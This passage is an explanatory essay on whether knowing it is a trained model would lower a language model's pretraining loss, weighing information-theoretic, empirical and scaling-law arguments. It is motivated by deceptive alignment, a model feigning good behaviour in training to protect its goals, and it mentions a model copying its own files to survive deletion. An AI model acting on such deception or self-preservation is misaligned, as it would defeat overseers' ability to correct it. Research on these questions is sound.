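# Whether knowing that it is a trained model lowers a language model's prediction loss

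## What the question asks and how an answer would be measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the network on a very large corpus of web pages, books, papers and computer code. Some of that corpus is about machine learning, including detailed descriptions of how companies build language models, so the network is trained on accounts of networks like itself. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, disagree about whether the network would predict the corpus any better if it represented the fact that those accounts apply to it.

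### Pretraining, loss and the gradient signal

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The network reads a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training program then looks up which token actually follows. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that true token:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{true token})$$

Loss is measured in nats. If the model gives the true token a probability of 0.1, the loss on that token is 2.30 nats. At a probability of 0.25, the loss falls to 1.39 nats, even though the model still gives a total probability of 0.75 to other tokens. A model's prediction loss is the average loss per token over many tokens, and lower is better.

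After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient signal, which is the direction and size of the change in loss if each of the network's weights moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In a standard network, the gradient on the true token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. It is 0.9 in the first example and 0.75 in the other, and it shrinks as the prediction improves. A change to the weights happens because it makes corpus text less surprising or because it comes along with a change that does, so pretraining does not favour knowledge for its own sake.

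The loss never reaches zero, because a text usually has many plausible continuations. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) makes this point and describes pretraining as minimising cross-entropy (the technical name for the average loss above) on a fixed body of data. It reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an assistant model, had a median uncertainty of 1.74 nats per token on ordinary web text, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens. The paper also notes that a network in pretraining never encounters the consequences of its own outputs, since the corpus stays the same whatever it predicts. People and animals can use self-knowledge to steer what happens to them next, but a network in pretraining can't. Self-knowledge could lower its loss only by helping it predict fixed text.

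A base model is a network that has only been through pretraining. It continues whatever text it receives, in whatever voice the text suggests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it to imitate chosen answers and often go on to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model scores answers and the language model is trained to produce answers that score well. *Who Put the I in AI* (2026), an analysis of machine self-report, asks which stage of a model's construction introduces its sentences about itself. This matters here because post-training teaches assistants to say "I am a language model" whether or not pretraining left them with any representation of the fact. An assistant's statements about itself are therefore weak evidence about what next-token prediction alone would produce.

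### Knowing about models and knowing that one is a model

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour in training, distinguishes general information about the world from self-locating information. General information includes how machine learning works, who does it and with what hardware. Self-locating information covers the model's own place in that world, including what sort of model it is, which company is training it and when. Carlsmith adapted the distinction from José Luis Ricón, who had complained on his blog Nintil that discussions of the topic kept conflating the two. Ricón wrote that GPT-4 could explain how language models work, but that this was knowledge about the world, not about itself as a thing in the world.

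*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap with an example from analytic philosophy. The actor Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt. If he reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, he will do nothing about it until it occurs to him that he may be the man in the story. That thought is different in kind from the facts a newspaper prints.

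More text about AI does not automatically supply that piece. Carlsmith made up a sentence telling its reader that if they are trying to predict the next token of the text, they are a language model in training at OpenAI, on a particular server. He doubted that any given model should conclude much from it. The same sentence reaches every model whose corpus contains it, whichever company is training the model, and it reaches human readers too.

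"The model knows what it is" can therefore mean several things, and it helps to keep four of them apart:

- *Language models exist.* This is general knowledge, and it plainly helps with predicting papers, news and forum posts about AI.
- *It is one of them.* This is self-locating knowledge of the barest sort, and it could be present without any idea of which model or whose.
- *It is in training now.* This adds a stage of development. The same network may later read similar text with its weights frozen, and where the text in the two stages is identical no reader could tell them apart.
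- *Its corpus came about in a certain way.* People chose the sources, set cut-off dates, filtered pages and removed duplicates. A published account of those steps is general knowledge. That the text now in front of the network went through them is a further claim, which ties the account to the network's own input.

A model could have any of the last three in part, and a benefit from one does not necessarily carry over to the rest. For example, showing that details of data filtering help prediction would not show that a network gains anything from representing that its weights are changing.

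"Situational awareness" is the usual name for general knowledge about AI combined with self-locating knowledge in a form the model can use. Usability matters in most definitions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) treats situational awareness as the skill of identifying which abstract knowledge is relevant to the model itself and applying it when choosing actions, and places this skill on a spectrum from basic to advanced. Berglund and colleagues set a demanding standard with three conditions: the model knows in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, it can recognise which stage it is in, and both pieces of knowledge are self-locating.

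### What a fact is worth to a predictor

Information theory gives a way to state how much a piece of knowledge could help. Let X be the next token, C the context (the text so far) and Z some further fact. Write H(X|C) for the average loss of an ideal predictor that sees only the context, and H(X|C,Z) for its average loss when it also has the fact. The value of the fact is the difference:

$$V(Z) = H(X \mid C) - H(X \mid C, Z)$$

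In a made-up corpus, half the recipes come from each of two websites. One site gives oven temperatures in Celsius 90% of the time, the other 10%. The next token is the unit, and nothing in the text so far shows which site the recipe came from. A model that doesn't know the site does best by assigning each unit a probability of 50%, which gives a loss of 0.693 nats. Knowing the site lowers the average loss to 0.325 nats, a reduction of 0.368 nats at this token.

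Knowing the site helps much less when the text already indicates the unit. If the text so far reads "preheat the oven to 180", the name of the site adds almost nothing. The gain over a whole corpus also depends on how often such tokens occur. If one token in ten thousand is of this kind, a gain of 0.368 nats on each lowers the average loss by less than 0.00004 nats. The 0.368 nats is itself an average. When the mostly Celsius site prints a rare Fahrenheit recipe, the informed predictor's loss is 2.30 nats and the ignorant one's is 0.69, though the informed predictor still has the lower average loss over many recipes.

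The useful fact in this calculation is about where a document came from, not about the predictor, so a human guesser with no connection to the corpus could use it equally well. Self-knowledge has value of its own in this sense only if Z is a fact about the network that distinguishes some training examples from others. If Z holds for every example, the two entropies are equal and V is zero, which is the core of the sceptical view.

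The formula describes an ideal predictor, though, and a real network falls short of one. Its loss is the sum of two terms:

$$\text{loss of the network} = H(X \mid C) + \text{gap}$$

The gap measures how far the network's probabilities are from the best available ones (it is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the network's). A representation can lower the loss by adding new information, as in the recipe example, or by narrowing the gap. It can narrow the gap if it lets a network of limited size work out regularities that it would otherwise miss or have to store one by one. A constant fact adds no new information, but the formula alone does not rule out that it could narrow the gap. Whether any fact about the network's own situation does so in practice is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what the network has already learned from examples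 by the time it could use the fact.

### Whether the knowledge is there, and why

It is easy to confuse whether a model has self-locating knowledge with whether it has that knowledge because the knowledge lowered its prediction loss. Berglund and colleagues centre their discussion of pretraining on the second question. They argue that if knowing it is a language model helps a model predict its training set, gradient updates will probably retain that knowledge and make it accessible.

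Berglund and colleagues allow that a model might acquire the knowledge even if it never helped predict a single token. They also allow that the knowledge might help in principle but bring no benefit in practice, because the network learns the same regularities from many examples before it can derive them from a description. So showing that some base model represents itself as a language model would not refute those who doubt that training creates an incentive to learn this, and proving that V is positive for some self-locating fact would not show that any network had learned it.

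Each question needs its own kind of measurement. A model's answers about "I" can come entirely from general knowledge, so asking it about itself is not enough to establish presence. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their measured behaviour at 0.24. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted that behaviour just as well, at 0.28, and the other models' answers about *themselves* predicted the target model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. The experiment tested the behavioural habits of assistants, so it does not bear directly on what pretraining teaches. It does show that a model can give a fluent and partly accurate description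 of itself from a theory of AI assistants, without self-location.

A stricter test is whether the knowledge changes what the model does. The formal version of Berglund and colleagues' definition requires a model to give an output whenever its knowledge about itself implies that the output would be best for it. They state this in terms of reward but note that a loss function could be used instead. In a rough version of the test for a base model, the model has learned from one document that the makers of its corpus removed a certain kind of page. With only general knowledge, it can answer questions about the removal, but if it also connects the removal to its own input, it should give such pages a lower probability when it reads the corpus. The lower probability could also come from a habit, a regularity that the network learned directly from never having seen such pages.

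Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher whom Ricón quotes at length, also used prediction error as evidence. She judged that GPT-3 had little situational awareness partly because it could not consistently predict text describing its own architecture, dataset and training. This failure suggests that GPT-3's knowledge was shallow. Success would have been harder to interpret, because a different model with good general knowledge of GPT-3 could predict the same text.

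Answering the causal question requires comparing losses. One could train two otherwise identical networks, only one of them on documents that describe how the corpus was made, and compare their losses on the tokens to which those documents are relevant. Or one could find the representation inside a trained network, disable it and measure how much the loss on ordinary corpus text increases. If the loss did not increase, that would suggest that the representation, though real, does not serve prediction.

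### Why people ask, and four answers

The question comes from arguments about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well during training only to keep training from changing its own goals. Such a model must know that it is in training, so Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call situational awareness a prerequisite. If pretraining does little or nothing to produce this awareness, developers have a longer period in which this kind of deception cannot start. Berglund and colleagues add that awareness which arises only in post-training may be easier to control.

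There are four views on whether and why pretraining would lead a model to self-knowledge. Ricón argues that it does not push a model that way, because training ignores whatever stays constant and the model is the same model throughout. Hubinger and colleagues hold that self-knowledge is only minimally relevant to the pretraining objective but does improve prediction, so gradient descent will eventually produce it. Others think the incentive comes from model-written text, which a network may be able to predict efficiently by drawing on its own workings, and they expect the incentive to grow as the corpus includes more of this text. The fourth view, which Berglund and colleagues treat as a real possibility, is that a network that learns enough about AI may come to represent itself as a language model without any gain in prediction, because a picture of the world is simpler with this fact than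 without it.

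## The view that self-knowledge cannot help because it never varies

A network in pretraining is a language model whether the text is a recipe, a court judgment or a paper about language models. Because this fact is the same for every page, it can't help the network distinguish one page from another. José Luis Ricón made this the core of his case in a 2023 post on Nintil. He presented the idea that training ignores constants as a heuristic behind his intuition, not as a knockdown argument.

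Ricón had first set out the opposing argument. It holds that a self-concept helps a model do well in training, that some setting of the weights would provide one, and that gradient descent finds such settings, so the model ends up with a self-concept. He disputed the first step, and Cotra's reply that developers already train models on text about being models did not persuade him. He also said his heuristic would fail if developers gave a model access to its own code and running instance, and occasionally deleted its files or crashed its servers. A model that copied its files would be more likely to reach the next round of training, so something like natural selection would favour knowing about the files. In that set-up, unlike in pretraining on a fixed corpus, the model's circumstances vary and its actions change them.

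David Wheaton (2023), in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, makes two claims about pretraining that fit with Ricón's. The first is that the vast majority of web text contains nothing from which a reader could work out that it is a machine learning model. The second is that a network gains nothing by learning that it is a model in training, because this is irrelevant to predicting the next word on the internet. The second claim matters more here. If the fact did help, a network could store it in its weights, since it never changes, and would not need a new cue on every page.

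In replies to comments on the essay, Wheaton added that the training program computes the loss only after the network has finished its prediction. The loss never appears in the network's input, so the network cannot directly observe that it is being scored. One commenter objected that GPT-3 probably had the relevant knowledge already, since it had learned about gradient descent. Wheaton agreed that GPT-3 would have the basic concepts, but thought that a model would probably need further training to apply them to itself.

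Möller (2023), in *Situational awareness in large language models*, reached similar doubts by thinking of a base model as a simulator of many characters. Möller allowed that the simulator might become situationally aware if this helped it predict the next token, but did not find that particularly likely. The post gives no detailed reason, though the simulator picture suggests one. The next word on a page written by a nurse depends on the nurse's situation, not on the fact that a neural network is reading the page. A network that let this fact influence its prediction would assign probability to words no nurse would write, so self-knowledge could raise the loss if the network failed to keep it from affecting such predictions. On deception, Möller argued more specifically that one character would have to take over the network and then model all the others well enough for the loss to keep falling,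 which training seemed unlikely to favour.

People still held this view in 2026. LessWrong's page on *Alignment Pretraining* describes efforts to make models safer by filtering their pretraining data or adding to it, for instance with stories about AIs that behave well. In June 2026 Alexandre Variengien argued on the same forum that such stories could backfire once models recognised them as fabricated. A commenter replied that for that to happen, a model would need to be situationally aware during pretraining or recall the documents in rich detail later. The commenter did not expect situational awareness during pretraining by default, even in models much more capable than current ones. Variengien agreed, arguing that a base model has no privileged personality, which is close to Möller's point. Neither cited measurements on base models.

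### The argument in information theory

For an ideal predictor, the constancy argument follows from the formula for V(Z), the value of a fact Z, in the previous section. That value also has an upper limit, where C is again the text so far:

$$V(Z) \le H(Z \mid C) \le H(Z)$$

A fact can't remove more uncertainty about the next token than there was uncertainty about the fact, and about a constant there is none.

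One might object that this describes a predictor with unlimited computing power. For a limited one, something that adds no information in Shannon's sense can still be useful. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. In principle an unlimited reader could decrypt it, so the plain text carries no extra information, yet any practical reader predicts far better from the plain text. They define usable information as the drop in the best achievable loss when a predictor from some limited family 𝒱 receives side information:

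$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f[\varnothing](X)\big] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f[Z](X)\big]$$

Here X is again the next token, ∅ means no side information, and "inf" means the lowest loss that any predictor in the family can reach or approach.

A constant still provides no usable information. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information is zero whenever the side information is independent of the target, and a constant is independent of everything. Their proof assumes that the family of predictors can ignore the side information and still make any prediction it could have made with it. Neural networks roughly satisfy this assumption, since a network can store a constant in its weights and do anything it could have done with that constant as an input.

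An ideal learner loses very little even if it has to discover a constant for itself. Suppose a learner starts by giving the true value of Z a probability of π and updates by Bayes' rule as it reads. Its total extra loss over the corpus, compared with a learner who knew Z from the start, is at most −ln π. If π is one in a million, the bound is 13.8 nats, which averages about 0.00000000001 nats per token over a trillion tokens.

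I think this is the best version of the sceptical view, and it is strong, but it assumes an ideal learner. Usable information is defined using the best predictor in the family, which training isn't guaranteed to find. Xu and colleagues treat finite samples separately, with an error bound that typically shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. The theorem also shows only that giving the best possible network the fact as an input would not improve its predictions, so it leaves open whether that network, or an earlier one in training toward it, represents the fact.

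### What networks do with constants

A network can come to depend on an input that never varies. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trained small language models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens. In some runs they put the same marker at the start of every input. Because the marker was always there, it carried no information, and it brought no gain. The validation loss was 2.69 with it and 2.69 to 2.70 without it. But removing the marker from the input of a model trained with it raised the loss to 7.56.

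The network had come to depend on the marker. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, components called attention heads move information between tokens. With the marker present, about 91% of the heads directed a large share of their attention to it. Barbero and colleagues argue that this gives a head a harmless place to put its attention when it has nothing to contribute, which keeps information from different tokens from mixing too much. Without the marker, the pattern disappeared. Models trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first instead, and predicted just as well.

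Context length, the number of tokens a network reads at once, is another constant of this kind. In further runs, Barbero and colleagues varied it between models while keeping the total amount of training text at 5 billion tokens. Models with a context of 128 tokens hardly developed the attention pattern, while those with longer contexts developed it strongly, though all reached comparable losses. Context length therefore shaped what each network learned, even though it was constant for that network. This mechanism only requires the network to learn a habit, not to represent how long its context is or even that it has one. A network could likewise learn habits suited to being a language model without representing that it is one.

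So Ricón's heuristic is wrong if "ignored" means that a constant leaves no trace, but it still holds if "ignored" means that the constant doesn't improve prediction. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the network processes it, is a harder case for the heuristic. The tokenizer always cuts a given text the same way. In GPT-2, the word "the" is a single token. The tokens "t" and "he" would also spell it, but the tokenizer never produces that sequence, so it never occurs in the training data.

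Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, found that models still give some probability to these impossible spellings. They then supplied the missing knowledge from outside, by ruling out the impossible sequences and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. If r is the probability that a string generated by the model contains no impossible spelling, the gain is the same for every real string:

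$$\text{reduction in loss} = -\log_2 r \text{ bits}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, the loss on Wikipedia text fell from 248.2 to 246.8 bits per string, and the loss on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, fell from 161.5 to 160.1. Both drops are 1.4 bits, which means r is about 0.38, so well over half of the strings the model would generate contain at least one impossible spelling. A method that needs less computation, which rules out forbidden tokens one step at a time, lowered the Wikipedia loss further, to 245.8 bits, but made no visible difference on the Penn Treebank.

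The rule held for every piece of text the model had trained on, but imposing it still lowered the loss because the network had not fully learned it. This narrowed the gap between the network and the ideal predictor described in the previous section without adding any information about the text. The gains were about 1% or less across the six models that Vieira and colleagues tested, even though the tokenizer affects every token in the corpus, so I expect a fact that bears on only a few tokens to help much less. The researchers also imposed the rule from outside, so the result does not show that a network would learn to represent it for itself.

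### Fewer examples and shorter rules

A constant can help a learner that falls short of the ideal by letting it generalise from fewer examples or by replacing many separate habits with one rule.

Physics has good examples of the first. If any scene of colliding objects is rotated as a whole, the correct prediction rotates with it. A network without this knowledge has to learn what a collision looks like from many angles, while a network that has it can apply one example to all of them. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with and without such built-in symmetries on a benchmark of interacting rigid bodies. The networks with the symmetries learned more from the same data. Ordinary networks could close that gap with transformed copies of the examples and enough passes over the data, but the networks with the symmetries did better at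 every computing budget tested.

The comparison supports the sceptics in one respect. Engineers built the symmetry into the networks before training began, but a language model would have to acquire self-knowledge during training, when it is already learning habits from ordinary examples. If a regularity is common, the model will probably learn the habit first, leaving little loss for self-knowledge to remove. Rare regularities are therefore a better place to look for a benefit.

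The tokenizer also illustrates the second way. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion possible pairs of neighbouring tokens. A list of about 50,000 merging rules almost entirely determines which pairs can occur. A network that learned the pairs one by one would use much of its capacity on them. Vieira and colleagues argue for building the constraint into a model because the parameters that had been modelling it can then model other patterns in the text. When they fine-tuned two GPT-2 models, the versions with the built-in constraint reached slightly but consistently lower losses than the ordinary versions, provided the training did not hold them too close to the original model.

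If 1,000 yes-or-no regularities all follow from one constant fact, a Bayesian learner that treats them as unrelated, and starts at even odds on each, incurs a loss of up to 693 nats in learning them. A learner that initially gives odds of one in a million to a single rule that implies them all incurs at most 13.8 nats. Averaged over a trillion tokens, the saving is negligible. It could become noticeable only if the number of such regularities kept growing with the corpus, so that the network continued to encounter cases it had not yet learned.

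On its own, "I am a language model in training" implies nothing about the next token. To be a rule of this kind, it would have to combine with other knowledge, such as a description of how developers assemble training corpora, to predict something about the text. Removing duplicates from the corpus is a possible test, since it affects a great many documents in a way that a short description covers. Some details of how a corpus was made, such as a document's source or the filter it passed, differ from one document to the next. The constancy argument applies to the bare facts of being a language model and being in training, but not to these details, because they have entropy.

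### Wheaton's argument from partial derivatives

Wheaton also makes an argument that does not depend on self-knowledge being constant. Deceptive alignment requires both situational awareness and long-term goals, since a model without such goals has no reason to deceive its trainers for later gains. Gradient descent follows partial derivatives, which measure the effect of changing one thing with everything else fixed. If each property is useless without the other, neither derivative points towards deception in a model that lacks both.

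A small model makes the argument easier to check. Let s be the degree of situational awareness and g the length of the model's goals, both zero at the start. Let b be the benefit of deception, which needs both, and c the cost of longer-term goals, which compete with predicting the current token:

$$L(s,g) = L_0 - b\,s\,g + c\,g$$

The derivative with respect to s is −bg, which is zero while g is zero, so training does not push the network towards situational awareness. The derivative with respect to g is c − bs, which equals c at the start. Since c is positive and training lowers the loss, training pushes against longer goals. If c were zero, the network would start at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but a small random increase in both properties would start them growing.

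The equation leaves out any direct benefit of situational awareness to prediction. Let a be the size of that benefit:

$$L(s,g) = L_0 - a\,s - b\,s\,g + c\,g$$

Now the derivative with respect to s at the start is −a. If a is positive, training favours situational awareness from the beginning, even without long-term goals or deception. The argument from partial derivatives rules out only the benefit that comes from deception.

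In this simple version, the push against long-term goals would also reverse once s exceeded c/b. Wheaton replies that pretraining is very long, and deception benefits a model only if it cares about what happens after the trainers' oversight ends, so making its goals *slightly* longer-term would bring no benefit even if it already knew its situation. If he is right, the product bsg overstates the benefit of deception, and his case against long-term goals could hold even if a is positive. But his case against situational awareness requires a to be zero, which is his claim that the fact that the model is a trained model is irrelevant to the next word.

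## The view that it helps a little and is learned late

In the last equation above, a is the direct benefit of situational awareness to prediction. Wheaton's case requires a to be zero, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats it as small and positive. Evan Hubinger and his four co-authors write that the incentive to become situationally aware is "only minimally relevant" to performance in pretraining, so a model may lack this awareness for a long time. They add that this period "should not last forever", because understanding how it fits into the world does help a model predict, and gaining that understanding eventually becomes the most efficient way left for gradient descent to lower the loss.

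"Minimally" implies a comparison with reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and its reward depends on what it does. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues also posted the argument on LessWrong, as *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, where the researcher Jacob Pfau asked why situational awareness should matter so little in pretraining. He expected it to help more as developers clean their data more strictly. The reply was that it does matter in pretraining, but less than in almost any set-up where the model acts directly in the world. Pfau's expectation is partly reasonable, because stricter cleaning moves a corpus further from the raw internet and so leaves more for knowledge of the cleaning to explain. But it also gives the network more examples from which to learn the effects of cleaning as habits.

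### Five ways it might help

A footnote in the paper lists five ways in which situational awareness could improve next-token prediction. It gives no worked examples, so the ones below are invented. Each can be checked against an imagined outsider who has read everything in the corpus about AI but is not a neural network and can't consult one. If the outsider would predict the token as well as a self-aware network, general knowledge about AI is enough.

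The first item is modelling how people curated the data. Suppose the makers of a corpus removed every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. The network is reading a forum post that begins "the referee was a complete". If it knows about the filter, it can move probability from swear words to milder insults. An outsider who knew that the post had passed the filter could do the same, as with the recipe websites earlier. The network still has to connect a published account of the filter with the page it is reading. The authors compare data collection to a camera pointed at the world. Pfau thinks their worries about how models will reason about such cameras conflict with calling the incentive minimal.

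Introspection could also help a network predict other AI systems. Suppose a blog post quotes a chatbot's attempt to count the letters in a long word. The outsider has read that chatbots get this wrong, but may not know which wrong number to expect. A network that reads text as tokens has the same trouble with letters, so its first guess may be wrong in the same way, which gives it evidence that the outsider lacks. But it could use this evidence without representing itself as a language model. It would only have to learn that its uncorrected guess is the best one in passages of this kind. The total gain would also depend on how much model-written text the corpus contains.

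The footnote suggests that introspection could also help a network predict machine-learning papers. A paper might report how far a network's accuracy on three-digit addition fell from 91% after the researchers removed one layer. The outsider would estimate the new accuracy from similar papers. A network could make a better estimate if it could work out how losing one of its own layers would affect it. Blandfort and Pawar's results on assistants' self-descriptions give little reason to expect that it can, and behaviour is presumably easier to introspect on than the effect of deleting a layer.

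General knowledge seems to cover almost everything needed to predict what AI laboratories do. If a news story says that a company postponed a launch because its model kept inventing quotations, a technology journalist could have guessed the reason. Another footnote in *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that a model given a description of its own situation could predict how a situationally aware human would respond, without being situationally aware itself. The people who run a laboratory know what their systems are, so a network can predict what the laboratory does by modelling them.

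Finally, a network may have to predict its own output. If developers sampled passages from a half-trained network and mixed them into the data it had yet to read, no other predictor could match the network on those passages, because it drew each word from its own probabilities. But in an ordinary run, developers collect the corpus before training starts, so it can contain text from the network's predecessors and none from the network itself. The paper's example is output that enters training through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which normally comes after pretraining.

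This difference in age is also a problem for introspection. A network in training is newer than the systems its corpus describes, and often more capable. If it judged those systems by its own abilities, it would expect them to make fewer mistakes than they did.

The authors did not measure any of these gains. The open problems they list include when language models predict other AI systems, when models predict themselves, and to what extent models know whether they are in training.

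### Why a small gain might come late

The claim that training will *eventually* produce situational awareness assumes that networks take the larger improvements first. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned an assumption of this kind into a theory. They conjecture that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a network either has or lacks. Some are more useful than others, and a well-trained network should acquire them in order of usefulness. The theory also assumes that the share of examples on which the k-th skill helps follows a power law:

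$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount whenever it applies, the loss that remains after a model has learned n skills is proportional to the total frequency of the skills it hasn't learned, which is proportional to n to the power −α. The average loss therefore falls smoothly even though each skill is learned abruptly. When training passes over the data once, Michaud and colleagues suppose that the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it applies, so a skill that applies a hundred times less often would take a hundred times as many steps.

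Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 small puzzles. The task in each puzzle was to tell whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones, and some puzzles came up far more often than others. Networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, and the loss on each one stayed flat for a while before dropping. In real language models, however, the loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump. Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete units.

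Self-knowledge might reduce prediction loss very little each time it applies, so measuring its value requires considering the size of the reduction as well as its frequency. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified linear network that learns many tasks at once. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the largest utility, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to it. A small gain on many tokens can therefore rank equally with a large gain on a few.

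Difficulty matters too, and it changes as the network learns. In the version of the theory by Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, the time needed to learn a skill is roughly

$$T \propto \frac{\kappa}{p}$$

where p is again how often the skill is needed and κ is how hard it is to learn given the skills the network already has. On 64 puzzles of equal difficulty, more frequent ones came earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. They then built puzzles in which one answer (the child) could be computed from another (the parent). When the two came up about equally often, networks learned the parents first. When the children came up five times as often, networks learned most of the children first, by direct routes that did not use the parents.

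If the analogy holds, that last result bears on self-knowledge. A corpus rarely requires a network to state facts about its own situation, but any traces that curation has left in the text appear all the time. The network would learn those traces directly and might learn the underlying fact much later. Minniti and colleagues worked with puzzles and the naming of numbers, and have not tested the theory on ordinary text.

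In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed real language models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to a trillion tokens of pretraining. They recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on 91 simple tasks. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, even though the models had trained on different data. Models learned copying first, and multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning late. In 54 of the 76 cases where a task combined two others, they learned the combined task no earlier than either part. To apply a description of data curation to its own input, a model must also combine two things, knowing the description and linking it to the input, so these results give some reason to expect this ability to come after the general knowledge. But in the other 22 cases the combined task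 came before at least one of its parts, and none of the tasks were about AI.

How late a model learns a rare skill also depends on the training method. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a toy model with two skills in *Physics of Skill Learning*. Under plain gradient descent, the delay for the rarer skill grew as 1/p, where p is that skill's frequency. Under a method that uses only the sign of each gradient component, the delay stayed constant however rare the skill was. Adam, which is commonly used to train language models, fell in between. When they used Adam to train a small network on two puzzles, one ten times rarer than the other, the rare one took only about twice as long to learn. Rarity may therefore delay a skill by much less than 1/p suggests.

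### How large the incentive could be

Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast when a capability will appear by estimating how often it would help with prediction. No such estimate exists for self-knowledge, so the figures in this example are made up. If self-knowledge lowered the loss by 0.01 nats on 2% of tokens, it would lower the average loss by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 nats per token.

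A scaling law, which relates a model's loss to its size and its training data, can convert this into an amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known one in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fit was wrong, because the fitting program had stopped too early and the paper had rounded the results. Their corrected fit is

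$$\text{loss} = 1.8172 + 2085.43\,D^{-0.3658} + 482.01\,N^{-0.3478}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the terms are 1.817, 0.075 and 0.081, so the loss is about 1.974 nats. To save 0.0002 nats through extra data alone, the data term has to fall from 0.0752 to 0.0750, which requires

$$\frac{D'}{D} = \left(\frac{0.0752}{0.0750}\right)^{1/0.3658} \approx 1.0073$$

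The assumed self-knowledge would therefore lower loss about as much as training on 0.73% more data, or 10 billion more tokens. If the training run took 100 days, the extra data would add about 17 hours.

The result depends heavily on the two invented figures:

| Saving per affected token (nats) | Share of tokens affected | Average saving (nats) | Extra data with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
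| 0.01 | 2% | 0.0002 | 0.73%, about 10 billion tokens |
| 0.001 | 2% | 0.00002 | 0.073%, about 1 billion tokens |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.00002 | 0.073%, about 1 billion tokens |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.000002 | 0.0073%, about 0.1 billion tokens |

The choice of scaling law matters much less. The original fit by Hoffmann and colleagues gives 0.49% for the first row, and two refits in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) give 1.1% and 1.2%. These figures are all extrapolations, because the training runs used for the fits had no more than about 500 billion tokens and models not much larger than 16 billion parameters.

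Even the saving in the first row is small, about 0.01% of the total loss. In relative terms, Vieira and colleagues gained over fifty times as much on Wikipedia text by imposing the tokenizer's rule. A saving of 0.0002 nats would also not show up in losses reported to two decimal places, as Barbero and colleagues report theirs. So if the view is right and the incentive is this size, comparing two ordinary training runs would probably not reveal it.

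The scaling law does support the idea that a fixed saving matters relatively more as training goes on, because extra data helps less as the corpus grows. By the corrected fit, a saving of 0.0002 nats equals the gain from only 0.06% more data for a model trained on 1.4 billion tokens, but from 1.75% more for one trained on 15 trillion. The formula compares finished runs rather than stages of a single run, but the same reasoning applies within a run, where small improvements make up a larger share of what is left once the easy ones run out.

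On the other hand, the small size of the average saving, 0.0002 nats, does not by itself explain late learning. A fact that saves 1 nat on one token in 5,000 has the same average saving, and it would come up 280 million times in 1.4 trillion tokens. Models can learn facts from far fewer occurrences. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked how models learn facts during pretraining, found that they learned some facts that occurred only one to ten times and forgot some that occurred more than a thousand times.

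If self-knowledge lowered loss as much as the first row assumes, only its difficulty could explain why networks learn it late. A network would need to know what language models are, how developers assemble a corpus, and that this applies to its own input before self-knowledge lowered its loss at all. If difficulty isn't the reason, the true reduction must be well below the first row's figure, perhaps because habits have already removed most of the loss that self-knowledge could remove.

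### Competition for capacity

The word "eventually" also implies that a network trained for long enough will learn everything that lowers its loss. But a network has a limited number of parameters, and patterns that lower the loss more may take up all of them.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 70 million parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with five facts such as a birth date and an employer. The biographies made up 20% of the training text, and learning them would certainly have lowered the loss on it. After 512 billion tokens, when the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, it could still recall almost none of the facts. When biographies made up more than 30% of the text, recall began to climb steadily.

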